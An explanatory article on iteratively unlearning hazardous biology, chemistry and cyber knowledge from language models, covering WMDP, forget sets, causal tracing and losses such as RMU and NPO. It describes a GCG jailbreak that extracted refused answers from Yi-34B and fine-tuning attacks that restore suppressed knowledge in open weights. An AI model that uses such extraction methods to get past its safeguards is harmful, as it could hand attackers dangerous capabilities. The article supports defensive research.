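# Iterative unlearning of hazardous knowledge: finding it, deleting it, testing whether it can be extracted, and repeating

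## What is an iterative unlearning loop, and what is it meant to achieve?

An iterative unlearning loop is a safety procedure meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The developer finds the knowledge, alters the model to delete it, and tests whether anyone can still extract it. If someone can, the developer repeats the process. Each pass through these steps is called a round.

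*Unlearning*, the deletion step, changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen knowledge, without retraining it from scratch. Here the target is hazardous knowledge, which is information that could materially help someone cause serious harm, mainly in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Most of the trouble with the procedure arises because a model can stop showing knowledge that it still has.

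### How the knowledge gets in, and why refusals leave it there

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word in a text. During training, the model predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct word more likely. After trillions of words, the model can write fluently, and its weights also hold a good deal of what those texts contained.

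A model can learn hazardous knowledge without being trained on a weapons manual, because virology papers and hacking tools are on the public web alongside ordinary pages. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) collected papers from PubMed, the public index of biomedical research, to represent hazardous biology, and crawled GitHub, where programmers share code, for material on computer attacks.

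Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way, but on a much smaller, hand-picked set of texts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant and to make the assistant decline dangerous requests. This refusal training is the main safeguard in use. It changes how the model responds to a request, but it doesn't specifically target the weights that encode the answer.

Li and colleagues reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question until Yi-34B, a freely downloadable model, refused to answer them. They then ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters that gets past the refusal, and obtained the answers in fewer than 50 search steps. Two questions are too few to count as a measurement, but they show why deletion is appealing. If the knowledge is really gone, an attacker who gets past the refusal still can't extract it from the model.

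### From personal records to dangerous capabilities

The idea of unlearning started with privacy. In 2015 Cao and Yang named the field in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Europe's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Cao and Yang pointed out that erasing someone's record from a database leaves its influence in every model trained on it.

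The obvious way to make a model forget a record is to delete the record and retrain. For Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, that took over a day. Cao and Yang instead rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended on its training data only through a small number of sums. To forget a record, they subtracted its contribution from each sum and recomputed the model, which took less than a second and left no trace of the record. They also intended the method for repairing detectors after an attacker has slipped false examples into the training data.

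A language model has no such sums to subtract from. Its weights result from a long chain of updates, each dependent on all the earlier ones. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting knowledge as spread across the parameters and tangled together, with no identifiable unit to remove. Retraining without the data still works in principle, but training Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized model by later standards, took about 1.7 million hours of processor time. *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) cites this figure as the reason exact deletion is impractical. Researchers therefore turned to approximate methods that adjust the existing weights.

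Meanwhile, the list of things to delete grew. The right to be forgotten is now in Article 17 of the EU's data protection regulation, though *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (2025) notes that researchers have recently questioned whether unlearning can fully deliver it. By 2024, the list also included stale facts, copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous capabilities, according to Liu's survey *Machine Unlearning in 2024*.

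Dangerous capabilities are harder to specify for deletion than personal data. Someone who asks a company to forget them can identify the record, but a developer worried about bioweapons faces a field of science with no clear boundary between safe and hazardous knowledge. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, therefore call privacy the most viable use of unlearning and are much more doubtful about other uses. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capability, which arises when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. Even if a model lost everything it had learned about writing exploits, it might still piece one together from basic programming concepts.

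### Removal and suppression

Researchers still judge unlearning methods that use less compute against the ideal of retraining the model without the offending data. Liu describes the goal as a model that is equivalent to the retrained one, or at least behaves like it, which is a much weaker standard.

Knowledge has been removed if it is no longer in the weights, so no method can recover it without teaching it to the model again. It has only been suppressed if it is still in the weights but the model doesn't reveal it under ordinary questioning. A developer may be unable to tell which has happened just by asking the model questions. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formally defines unlearning as successful if the model behaves similarly to a retrained one and gives uninformative or irrelevant output when asked about the deleted data. A model could meet this definition while still storing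 every deleted fact, as long as it produced gibberish when asked about them.

There is good reason to suspect that this happens often. Barez and colleagues write that methods based on fine-tuning typically "mask rather than eliminate capabilities". Shankar and colleagues, who reviewed the literature up to mid-2026, conclude that none of the families of methods they covered matches a retrained model in the strict sense. They also describe an intermediate state in which deletion has weakened the model's internal traces of the knowledge without erasing them. This is a deeper form of suppression, because the knowledge is still in the weights.

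### The procedure

Two collections of text steer the loop. The forget set holds the texts or questions that stand for the knowledge to delete. The retain set does the same for the knowledge to keep. In the notation of *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, an unlearning algorithm $\mathcal{U}$ takes the original model and both sets and returns a new model:

$$f_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{U}(f_{\text{base}}, D_{\text{forget}}, D_{\text{retain}})$$

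A loop wraps this single operation in a search before it and an attack after it.

1. Find. The input is the model and an account of the harm to prevent. The developer works out which hazardous facts the model holds and gathers texts that represent them. The output is a forget set and a retain set. The decision is where to draw the line between them.
2. Delete. The input is a set of weights and the two sets of text. The developer changes the weights so that the model fails on the forget set and carries on as before on the retain set. The output is a new set of weights. The decision is how hard to push, because harder deletion tends to damage more of what should stay.
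3. Test. The input is the new weights, along with questions and attacks that played no part in the deletion. An extraction test tries to get the knowledge out by questions alone. A relearning test trains the model further and watches how much returns, and how fast. The developer also measures collateral loss, the harmless knowledge or skill that went with the rest. The output is a set of scores, and the decision is whether they are good enough against the attacker the developer expects.
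4. Repeat or stop. The input is those scores. If knowledge came back, the developer adds whatever the attack exposed to the forget set and returns to the start. If nothing did, or if the collateral loss has outgrown the benefit, the loop ends. The output is a model to release, a further round, or a decision not to rely on unlearning at all.

*Reveal and Release* (2025) gives a concrete version. Its starting point is that a developer may not have the texts behind the unwanted knowledge, so the model itself generates the forget set. The deletion then works by arithmetic on the weights. The method trains a small add-on module on the forget set, which makes the model better at the unwanted material, and subtracts that module from the model. In each later round it trains a retain module on the material to keep and adds it, then trains a fresh forget module on the updated model and subtracts that.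 Write $W_0$ for the weights after the first subtraction, and $R_t$ and $F_t$ for the retain and forget modules of round $t$. Each later round then does this:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + b_t R_t - a_t F_t$$

The numbers $b_t$ and $a_t$ set how strongly to add one module and subtract the other. The subtraction is repeated because the first one leaves residues, which the next forget module can pick up. One score tracks forgetting and another tracks usefulness.

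### WMDP, the usual yardstick

The test step needs questions about weapons, which are awkward to publish. Before 2024, the companies and governments that had such tests mostly kept them private, so outside researchers could not use them to compare deletion methods. Each test also covered only a few specific routes to harm. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, and the data company Scale AI therefore brought together academics and technical consultants to write a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which cost over $200,000 to develop. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, which announced the project, gave the test's size as 4,157 questions. The version that researchers now use has 3,668, in three parts.

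| Part | Questions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | Past bioweapons, research that enhances pathogens, viral engineering, laboratory tests of viruses |
| Cybersecurity | 1,987 | Scouting a target, finding weaknesses and writing exploits, breaking in, keeping control afterwards |
| Chemistry | 408 | Obtaining materials, synthesis, purification, transport, use |

Every question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%, the chance level. The writers started with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker would proceed, and asked what the attacker would need to know at each step. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

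Models score well on it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested four openly released models, which scored 78.1% to 86.4% on biology and 64.6% to 76.5% on chemistry.

The name includes the word "proxy" because the questions stand in for truly dangerous ones, which would help attackers if they were published with their answers. Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about the dangerous material's precursors, its near neighbours, and some of its components, mostly those whose main use is in attacks. They removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. They were betting that a model that loses this related knowledge will also lose the dangerous knowledge.

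They tested this assumption with 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to release. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent support, but it comes from a single small model, and the test did not cover computer attacks or chemistry. They did not try to delete chemistry knowledge because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability.

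Answering multiple-choice questions correctly is also different from being able to build something. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part, cautions that scores on a forced-choice test do not directly establish differences in a model's capability for misuse. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model with a high score may hold the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. They think low scores are more informative, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge.

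That last inference is reasonable for an unmodified model but much less reliable for an unlearned one, because a method that breaks the link between stored knowledge and the chosen answer will lower the score while leaving the knowledge intact.

### Who is attacking?

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can do. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it, an attacker can only send questions and read the replies. They can rephrase, invent a cover story, or run an automated search for odd strings that disrupt the model's usual behavior, but they have no access to the weights. In this setting, knowledge that no question can elicit does no harm, even if it is still in the weights, so suppression is enough if it holds up against a persistent attacker.

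Anyone can download an open-weight model, inspect it, and fine-tune it on any data, and the developer cannot take it back. An attacker can train away the suppression instead of searching for a clever question, so only removing the knowledge helps. According to Barez and colleagues, even a small amount of harmless, unrelated training data can be enough to bring deleted knowledge back.

Li and colleagues, for example, applied RMU, their own deletion method, to Zephyr-7B. RMU scrambles the model's internal signals on forget-set text. The model's biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, not far above chance, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only a point. This is a good result for a company that serves the model from its own machines, but it could be nearly worthless to a developer about to publish the weights. The developer can't tell from the score, because it was measured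 by questioning a model that nobody had altered since the deletion.

The paper excludes fine-tuning after unlearning from the attacks it considers, on the grounds that a company with a closed model can always run the deletion last, just before putting the model into service. The same reasoning covers customers who fine-tune a model through the company's interface but never hold the weights, because the company can delete again after they finish. It does not apply to weights that outsiders have already downloaded, and the authors state that their work does not address relearning in open models.

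Shankar and colleagues take the stricter view that hazardous knowledge should generally be removed, because the people who want it range from casual questioners to experts with full access. They consider suppression enough for copyrighted text, since the harm lies in the output itself. Requiring removal of hazardous knowledge seems right for any model whose weights are public or might leak, but it is probably stricter than necessary for a well-guarded closed model.

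### Why go round more than once?

Unlearning may need to be repeated because a single deletion can be incomplete or aimed at the wrong target. Barez and colleagues argue for a loop mainly because of the second problem. Most methods work from a fixed forget set, but they argue that developers seldom know at the outset exactly what belongs in it. Developers find out as people discover new ways to elicit the harmful capability.

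They compare this to reinforcement learning, where engineers train a system by rewarding it for a score. The system finds an unintended way to raise the score, the engineers rewrite the reward, and the cycle repeats. A forget set is likewise a first attempt at specifying something like "the dangerous part of virology", and the test step shows where the attempt fell short. Several rounds also let the developer adjust the balance between deleting thoroughly and sparing everything else, which is hard to set correctly in advance.

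A forget set can be too broad as well as too narrow. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports that forget sets fixed in advance often fail to match what the model has memorised. Trying to delete facts the model has barely memorised can still change its weights substantially and damage knowledge it should keep. A second round might therefore benefit from removing some items from the forget set.

This is an argument, not an experimental result, and the comparison with reward design isn't entirely reassuring. Rewriting a reward fixes the loophole somebody found, but people may keep finding new ones.

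Barez and colleagues also warn that damage accumulates over successive deletions. Current methods usually delete only part of the target knowledge and do some harm to the model. Each deletion starts with a model that earlier ones have already degraded, so after enough rounds the model may become unstable or lose valuable knowledge that nobody meant to remove. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found a "persistent trade-off" in repairing models, in which restoring lost knowledge could bring harmful content back or open new gaps.

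The warning concerns deletion requests that arrive one after another, and it applies to the loop only if each round starts from the weights the last one produced. A developer who still has the original model can instead take the longer forget set produced by three rounds of testing and run a single deletion on that model. Barez and colleagues leave open a related question, whether to save up requests and carry them out together. Starting again from the original model would keep what the rounds taught about the target without accumulating damage from each round, but the developer would have to repeat the deletion work each time. It would not reduce the damage from a longer forget set, which requires removing more from the model at once.

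## How does the loop find the knowledge to delete?

A developer has to decide which knowledge is dangerous. This is a question about biology or computer security, and answering it doesn't require looking inside the model. Every unlearning method requires a specification of what to delete, which a forget set provides. The developer may also try to work out where in the network's weights the knowledge is stored, but many methods don't require this.

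### Expert forget sets

The standard forget sets come from WMDP. According to *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), WMDP's makers started with a threat model, chose the subfields and kinds of knowledge that mattered to it, picked good databases, and filtered those for relevant documents. This produced collections of biology papers and GitHub code. The developer uses these documents for the deletion and saves WMDP's multiple-choice questions for the test. If the developer trained on the questions instead, a low score might only show that the model had stopped answering those particular questions.

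Each of these stages requires expert judgement, and a good forget set for virology is little help in deciding what to collect for another field. Publishing a forget set is also as problematic as publishing test questions, because a well-chosen collection of the most dangerous papers would give an attacker a reading list.

Taking shortcuts when collecting the text to unlearn can damage a model's other abilities. Zhu and colleagues used RMU on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, with CTFTime, a cybersecurity set that another team had scraped from relevant sites and filtered by length or keyword. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 41.5% to 27.0%, close to chance, but its score on a set of school maths problems also fell, from 50.2% to 4.5%. With the expert set, the cybersecurity score fell slightly further, to 24.4%, while the maths score fell only to 48.2%. The model and the deletion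 method were the same, so the difference came from the text.

### Forget sets written by a model

Zhu and colleagues wanted to avoid expert labour altogether. The user of their method supplies a single keyword, such as "biosecurity", and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a textbook on the subject in three steps.

1. It names 10 subfields.
2. For each subfield it writes 20 bullet points at each of four levels: elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD. That makes 800 bullet points.
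3. It expands every bullet point into five textbook-style chapters, or 4,000 in all.

The researchers then split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set. They tried it on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B with three deletion methods: RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). To compare forget sets, they combined forgetting and damage in one score:

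$$\mathcal{U} = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

Here $S_f$ is the percentage change in the WMDP score and $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three tests of general ability. Higher is better, and a deletion that halved the WMDP score and left the general ability scores unchanged would get 25.

| Model and method | Biology, expert set | Biology, textbook set | Cybersecurity, expert set | Cybersecurity, textbook set |
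|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.7 | 19.5 |
| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 2.0 | 20.3 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 13.5 | 9.8 |

The paper calls the textbook sets comparable to the expert ones. That seems fair for cybersecurity, where the expert set did better in four of the six pairings, but by less than a point in three of those. It is generous for biology, where the expert set did better in five of six, and some of the gaps are large. With RMU on Llama 3, the expert papers lowered the biology score from 71.0% to 27.8%, while the textbook lowered it only to 49.2%.

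The textbooks did better against other automatic methods. One prompted GPT-4o-mini for a plain list of key facts, and another used it to pick relevant passages from two large text collections. The textbook set beat both in eight of the twelve pairings. Zhu and colleagues attribute this partly to variety, which they tested by removing the steps one at a time. Without the subfields, levels and bullet points, the text became more repetitive and the average biology score fell from 17.8 to 14.2. The cybersecurity score hardly changed, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

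When the target was knowledge of the Harry Potter novels, the textbook set scored higher than excerpts from the novels. The size of that advantage is uncertain because two of the six pairs in the results have identical component scores but different totals. Still, the result suggests that the best text for deleting a subject need not be the text the model learned it from.

All these figures make the results look somewhat better than they are. For every forget set, the researchers tried many settings of the deletion method and reported the best three, choosing them partly by the WMDP score itself. They also measured forgetting only with multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed.

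Generating the forget set from a keyword speeds up the loop. If a test exposes a gap, the developer can enter a new keyword and get a new forget set without hiring anyone. The model being unlearned can write the set itself, since Mistral's own textbooks worked about as well as GPT-4o-mini's. The drawback is that a single keyword determines what is treated as dangerous. A biosecurity textbook that starts at elementary-school level will contain a lot that nobody wants to delete.

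### Tracing a fact through the network

Zhu and colleagues used RMU to change the fifth, sixth and seventh layers of the network, whatever the subject. A more ambitious approach is to find the parts of the model that hold the knowledge and change only those. In principle this would do less damage, and it might also remove knowledge that a less targeted method only suppresses.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or piece of a word, it carries a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Researchers call the heads and MLPs components.

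The basic way to attribute a fact to components is to intervene on them one at a time, a technique called activation patching. Causal tracing, a well-known version, works roughly like this:

1. Give the model a prompt that it completes correctly, such as an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of", and record the output of every component.
2. Corrupt the prompt, for instance by garbling the name, so that the model no longer gives the right sport.
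3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's output with the recorded one.
4. Measure how far the probability of the right sport recovers. That is the component's score.
5. Do the same for every other component, and keep the ones with high scores.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, write $S(c)$ for the score of component $c$ and $C$ for the set of all components. The part of the network to edit is then

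$$C_\tau = \{\, c \in C : |S(c)| > \tau \,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Running the model once per component is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the scores together from how sensitive the answer is to a tiny change in each component.

Researchers used to check a trace like this by editing the components it pointed to. If the model's answer changed, they took the location to be right. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this reasoning. An edit to the traced component can succeed even if editing elsewhere would work as well or better, and even if edits don't generally work better where the trace is stronger. The paper also found that tracing did not reliably predict where an edit would work best, which is a problem for using it to choose where to delete knowledge.

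### Components that look facts up

Guo and colleagues' explanation and remedy build on earlier research that divided factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, when the model processes an athlete's name, for example, MLPs in certain layers add information about the athlete, including the sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, at the end of the prompt, other components pick out the sport and turn it into an answer.

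Causal tracing scores components by their effect on the answer. The extraction components affect it directly and serve many different facts, whereas lookup is spread more thinly. Guo and colleagues therefore expected tracing to favour extraction, and confirmed this by examining which weights each method changed. Editing the extraction components counts as suppression in this report, because it blocks one way of extracting the sport but leaves it in the residual stream, where it may still be retrieved with a differently worded question.

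To find the lookup stage, they had to look at the model's intermediate signals instead of its answer. For sports, they trained a probe on each layer, which is a simple classifier that tries to predict the athlete's sport from the model's internal signals. Where the probes' accuracy rises sharply from one layer to the next, the model must be adding information about the sport, so they took those layers' MLPs as the lookup stage.

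Probes need a small number of possible answers, so they didn't suit CounterFact, a collection of miscellaneous facts. The researchers instead used path patching, which corrupts the signal along a single route between two components. They first found the components that directly affect the answer and treated them as the extraction stage. They then looked for the MLPs that had the largest effect on the answer through those components.

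The experiments covered Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In one task, the researchers picked 16 or 64 athletes out of 1,567 and trained the model to name a wrong sport for each. In another, they trained it to answer "golf" for every player of one sport. Training rewarded the new answers, correct answers about everyone else, and ordinary text prediction together. The researchers updated only the weights in the chosen components, and set the threshold $\tau$ so that lookup, output tracing and random selection each made the same number of weights trainable.

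The original prompt was too easy a test because the model had trained on it, so the researchers also asked about the same facts in multiple-choice questions. For a relearning test, they retrained the edited model on the true answers to half the altered facts and checked whether it also recovered the held-out half, which would show that it still stored those facts.

Edits to the lookup components were the most robust. The original answers were harder to elicit with multiple-choice questions, and relearning brought back the held-out facts slowly or not at all. Probes also showed that these edits had changed the internal signals more than edits elsewhere. Choosing components by output tracing often did no better than letting the whole model change, and sometimes did worse. These results support the doubts from 2023 for output tracing, which is a poor guide to where to edit, but tracing the lookup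 seems to work much better.

It is unclear how far this carries over to hazardous knowledge. An athlete's sport is a single word, and there were only three possible sports. The researchers located the lookup stage by hand, separately for each dataset. Most of the tests also replaced a fact with a false one instead of leaving the model with no answer. Virology involves thousands of connected facts, many of them procedures with no one-word answer to trace.

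### Features and neurons

One attempt to locate hazardous biology knowledge used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal signal as a combination of a few features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. In 2024, *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* reported that adjusting single biology features in two small Gemma models could make them fail some of WMDP's biology questions, with little effect on other subjects. Setting a feature to zero didn't work. The researchers had to push it below zero, which suggests that the feature could affect the model's answers but wasn't where the facts were stored. Adjusting several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

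Training an autoencoder is extra work, and in 2026 several groups argued that the model's own neurons might do instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons gave as sparse a description of a model's computation as autoencoder features did, and introduced a method for tracing answers back to neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, also favoured neurons, finding that short descriptions could capture what they do. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that their colleague Nick Cammarata now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

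*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested whether neurons in open-weight models could be used to detect harmful text without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons, using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and what each one contributed to the model's output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

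That makes neurons most useful early on, when a developer may have no labelled examples and a neuron that responds to exploit code could help gather some. Once the developer has a decent forget set, a classifier trained on it will probably work better than the neuron. A neuron that reliably fires on text about hacking shows that the model can detect the subject, but the model may store facts about hacking elsewhere.

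### Where the search fails

The simplest failure is leaving knowledge off the list of what to delete. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient, John, who has diabetes. A model that loses this fact can still infer it if it retains the facts that John takes insulin and that insulin treats diabetes. They tested the idea with 12 invented people, each with 10 attributes. For every attribute, they wrote one question that stated the fact and another from which a reader could infer it.

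They trained Llama 2 7B on both kinds of question and then deleted only the direct ones. The deletion worked less well than it did on a copy that had never seen the related facts. It worked much better when they deleted the related facts too, so the original forget set was too narrow. The paper concludes that the model was reasoning its way back to the deleted facts. A simpler explanation is that the related questions had taught the model the same facts in other words.

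Wang and colleagues also found that deleting a fact partly weakened its neighbours, because related facts pull on the weights in similar directions. They measure this with the cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients, where a gradient is the direction of change that makes an answer more likely:

$$\mathcal{R}_\theta(k, k') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(y \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(y' \mid x')\big)$$

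Here $k$ is the deleted fact, with question $x$ and answer $y$, and $k'$ is its neighbour. A similarity score near 1 means that updating the weights to forget one fact also pushes them to forget the other. This effect stopped once the model had forgotten the target fact. UIPE addresses this by moving the weights further in the direction they have already moved, so nobody has to list the neighbours. But a harmless fact can be as close a neighbour as a dangerous one, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish between them.

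Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a press account of the Anthropic study, reports the researchers' view that a trained model might never fully forget cybersecurity knowledge that was missing from the forget set.

Even a fact on the list can survive deletion if the model stores it in several places. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off and found that they usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong. These neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a developer could recognise them, but finding them all is difficult. A threshold like $\tau$ discards components with small individual effects, and a fact spread over many neurons may survive in those components. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it may be possible to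 make sense of some of what a neuron does but hard to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. Deletion needs a complete picture, although many other purposes do not.

The parts of the network that process hazardous subjects also process harmless ones. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" when the text concerns either a password-cracking program or the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to make the model worse at hacking could also damage its knowledge of the Bible.

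Dangerous and ordinary biology overlap much more. When Zhu and colleagues used the expert biology set with RMU on Mistral, the model's score fell from 72.9% to 60.4% on a college biology test and from 57.8% to 44.3% in college medicine. With RR and the passages that GPT-4o-mini picked from existing text, the college biology score dropped to 25.0%, which is chance level. The damage depends heavily on the model and the method, since Llama 3 lost less than two points in college biology with RMU and the expert set. A careful choice of text and method can therefore spare a good deal of ordinary science. But when a vaccine researcher and an attacker need the same fact, the developer has to either keep it for both or delete it for both.

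## How is the knowledge deleted, and what changes inside the model?

Developers delete knowledge mostly by training the model further. In ordinary training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, a formula that measures the model's error. Most unlearning methods use the same algorithm with a different loss. One term in the new loss rewards failure on the forget set, and another rewards normal behaviour on the retain set.

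Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) make the forget-set text less probable, while RMU disrupts the model's internal activations. Task-vector subtraction changes the weights by arithmetic, without a forget term in the training loss. All of these methods can lower a test score, but what remains in the model afterward differs by method.

### Making the text less probable

Gradient ascent runs training backwards. Write $p_\theta(x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to a text $x$. Ordinary training raises the logarithm of this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it for every text in the forget set. Without a counterweight this soon wrecks the model, because a change that makes virology papers improbable tends to make ordinary English improbable too. Developers therefore add a retain term:

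$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over texts drawn from the set named beneath it, and the positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain set. Since training lowers $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}$, it pushes the first average down and the second up.

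The first average in this formula has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall towards minus infinity. The algorithm therefore keeps lowering the probability of a passage that is already very unlikely under the model. The weights keep changing long after the knowledge has stopped appearing in the outputs, which damages the model's other abilities.

NPO, which dates from 2024, adds a brake. It adapts preference training, in which developers show a model a better and a worse answer and train it to favour the better one. NPO uses only worse answers, which are the texts of the forget set:

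$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that the original model gave to the text, which stays fixed, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls the brake. Developers usually add the same retain term as before. Write $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)$. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes on each text in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with the strength multiplied by

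$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $r$ and $w$ are both 1 and NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. The push weakens as the text becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about two-thirds of its initial strength when the text is a thousand times less probable, and to about 2% at a factor of $10^{20}$. A 50-word passage reaches that factor when each word becomes about two and a half times less probable. If $\beta$ is close to zero, $w$ stays near 1 and the push barely weakens.

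Both losses depend only on the probability the model assigns to the text, not on how the model lowers it. A change that blocks the answer just before the output therefore satisfies them as well as one that erases the underlying fact.

### Subtracting what the model learned

Task-vector subtraction starts by making the problem worse. The developer copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on the forget set, so that it gets better at the hazardous material. The difference between the two sets of weights is called the task vector, and the developer subtracts it from the original:

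$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{base}} - s\,(\theta_{\text{forget}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The original weights are $\theta_{\text{base}}$, the copy's weights after fine-tuning are $\theta_{\text{forget}}$, and $s$ is a positive number that sets how much to subtract. *Reveal and Release*, the looped method described earlier, repeats this subtraction in every round.

The method assumes that if training on a subject moves the weights in one direction, moving them in the opposite direction will remove knowledge of that subject. This may not work cleanly, for two reasons. First, fine-tuning on virology papers also teaches the style and vocabulary of scientific papers, so the subtraction removes those too. Second, the task vector records what the copy learned from the texts, which may differ from what the original already knew. If the original had memorized a paper, training on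 it again would hardly change the weights, so there would be little to subtract.

### How RMU scrambles the signal

RMU targets the model's internal signal, the residual stream, rather than its output. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggested that later layers have difficulty processing this signal if it is much larger than usual early in the network. RMU therefore trains the model to produce a very large, meaningless signal when given hazardous text.

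1. The developer draws a random list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each number in the residual stream, and scales the list to length 1. This is the target direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays the same throughout training.
2. The developer picks a layer $\ell$ and a large number $c$, so that the full target is $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$.
3. The model reads a text from the forget set, and the forget loss measures how far its signal at layer $\ell$ is from the target.
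4. The model and a frozen copy of the original both read a text from the retain set, and the retain loss measures how far apart their signals are.
5. The algorithm adjusts the weights to lower both losses, then moves on to the next pair of texts.

The forget loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u} \big\|_2^2\right]$$

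where $x_f$ is a text from the forget set, $L_f$ is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $t$ is one of those tokens. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the signal at layer $\ell$ for that token in the model under training. The double bars with the two small 2s mean squared distance: subtract the two lists number by number, square each difference, and add up the squares.

The retain loss has the same form, but its target is the signal in the original model, $M_{\text{frozen}}(t)$:

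$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_r$ is a text from the retain set and $L_r$ is its length in tokens. The full loss adds the two, with a positive number $\alpha$ that sets the weight of the retain loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

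Only layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it are updated. Li and colleagues found this sufficient, and it saves enough memory to make the method practical on larger models. To delete knowledge from two subjects, they alternated between updates on biology and updates on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology and computing texts to use as the retain set, but RMU worked better with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because texts close to the forget set tended to reteach what the forget loss was disrupting. With Wikitext, however, nothing in the training distinguishes dangerous virology from introductory virology, so the model lost a good deal of both.

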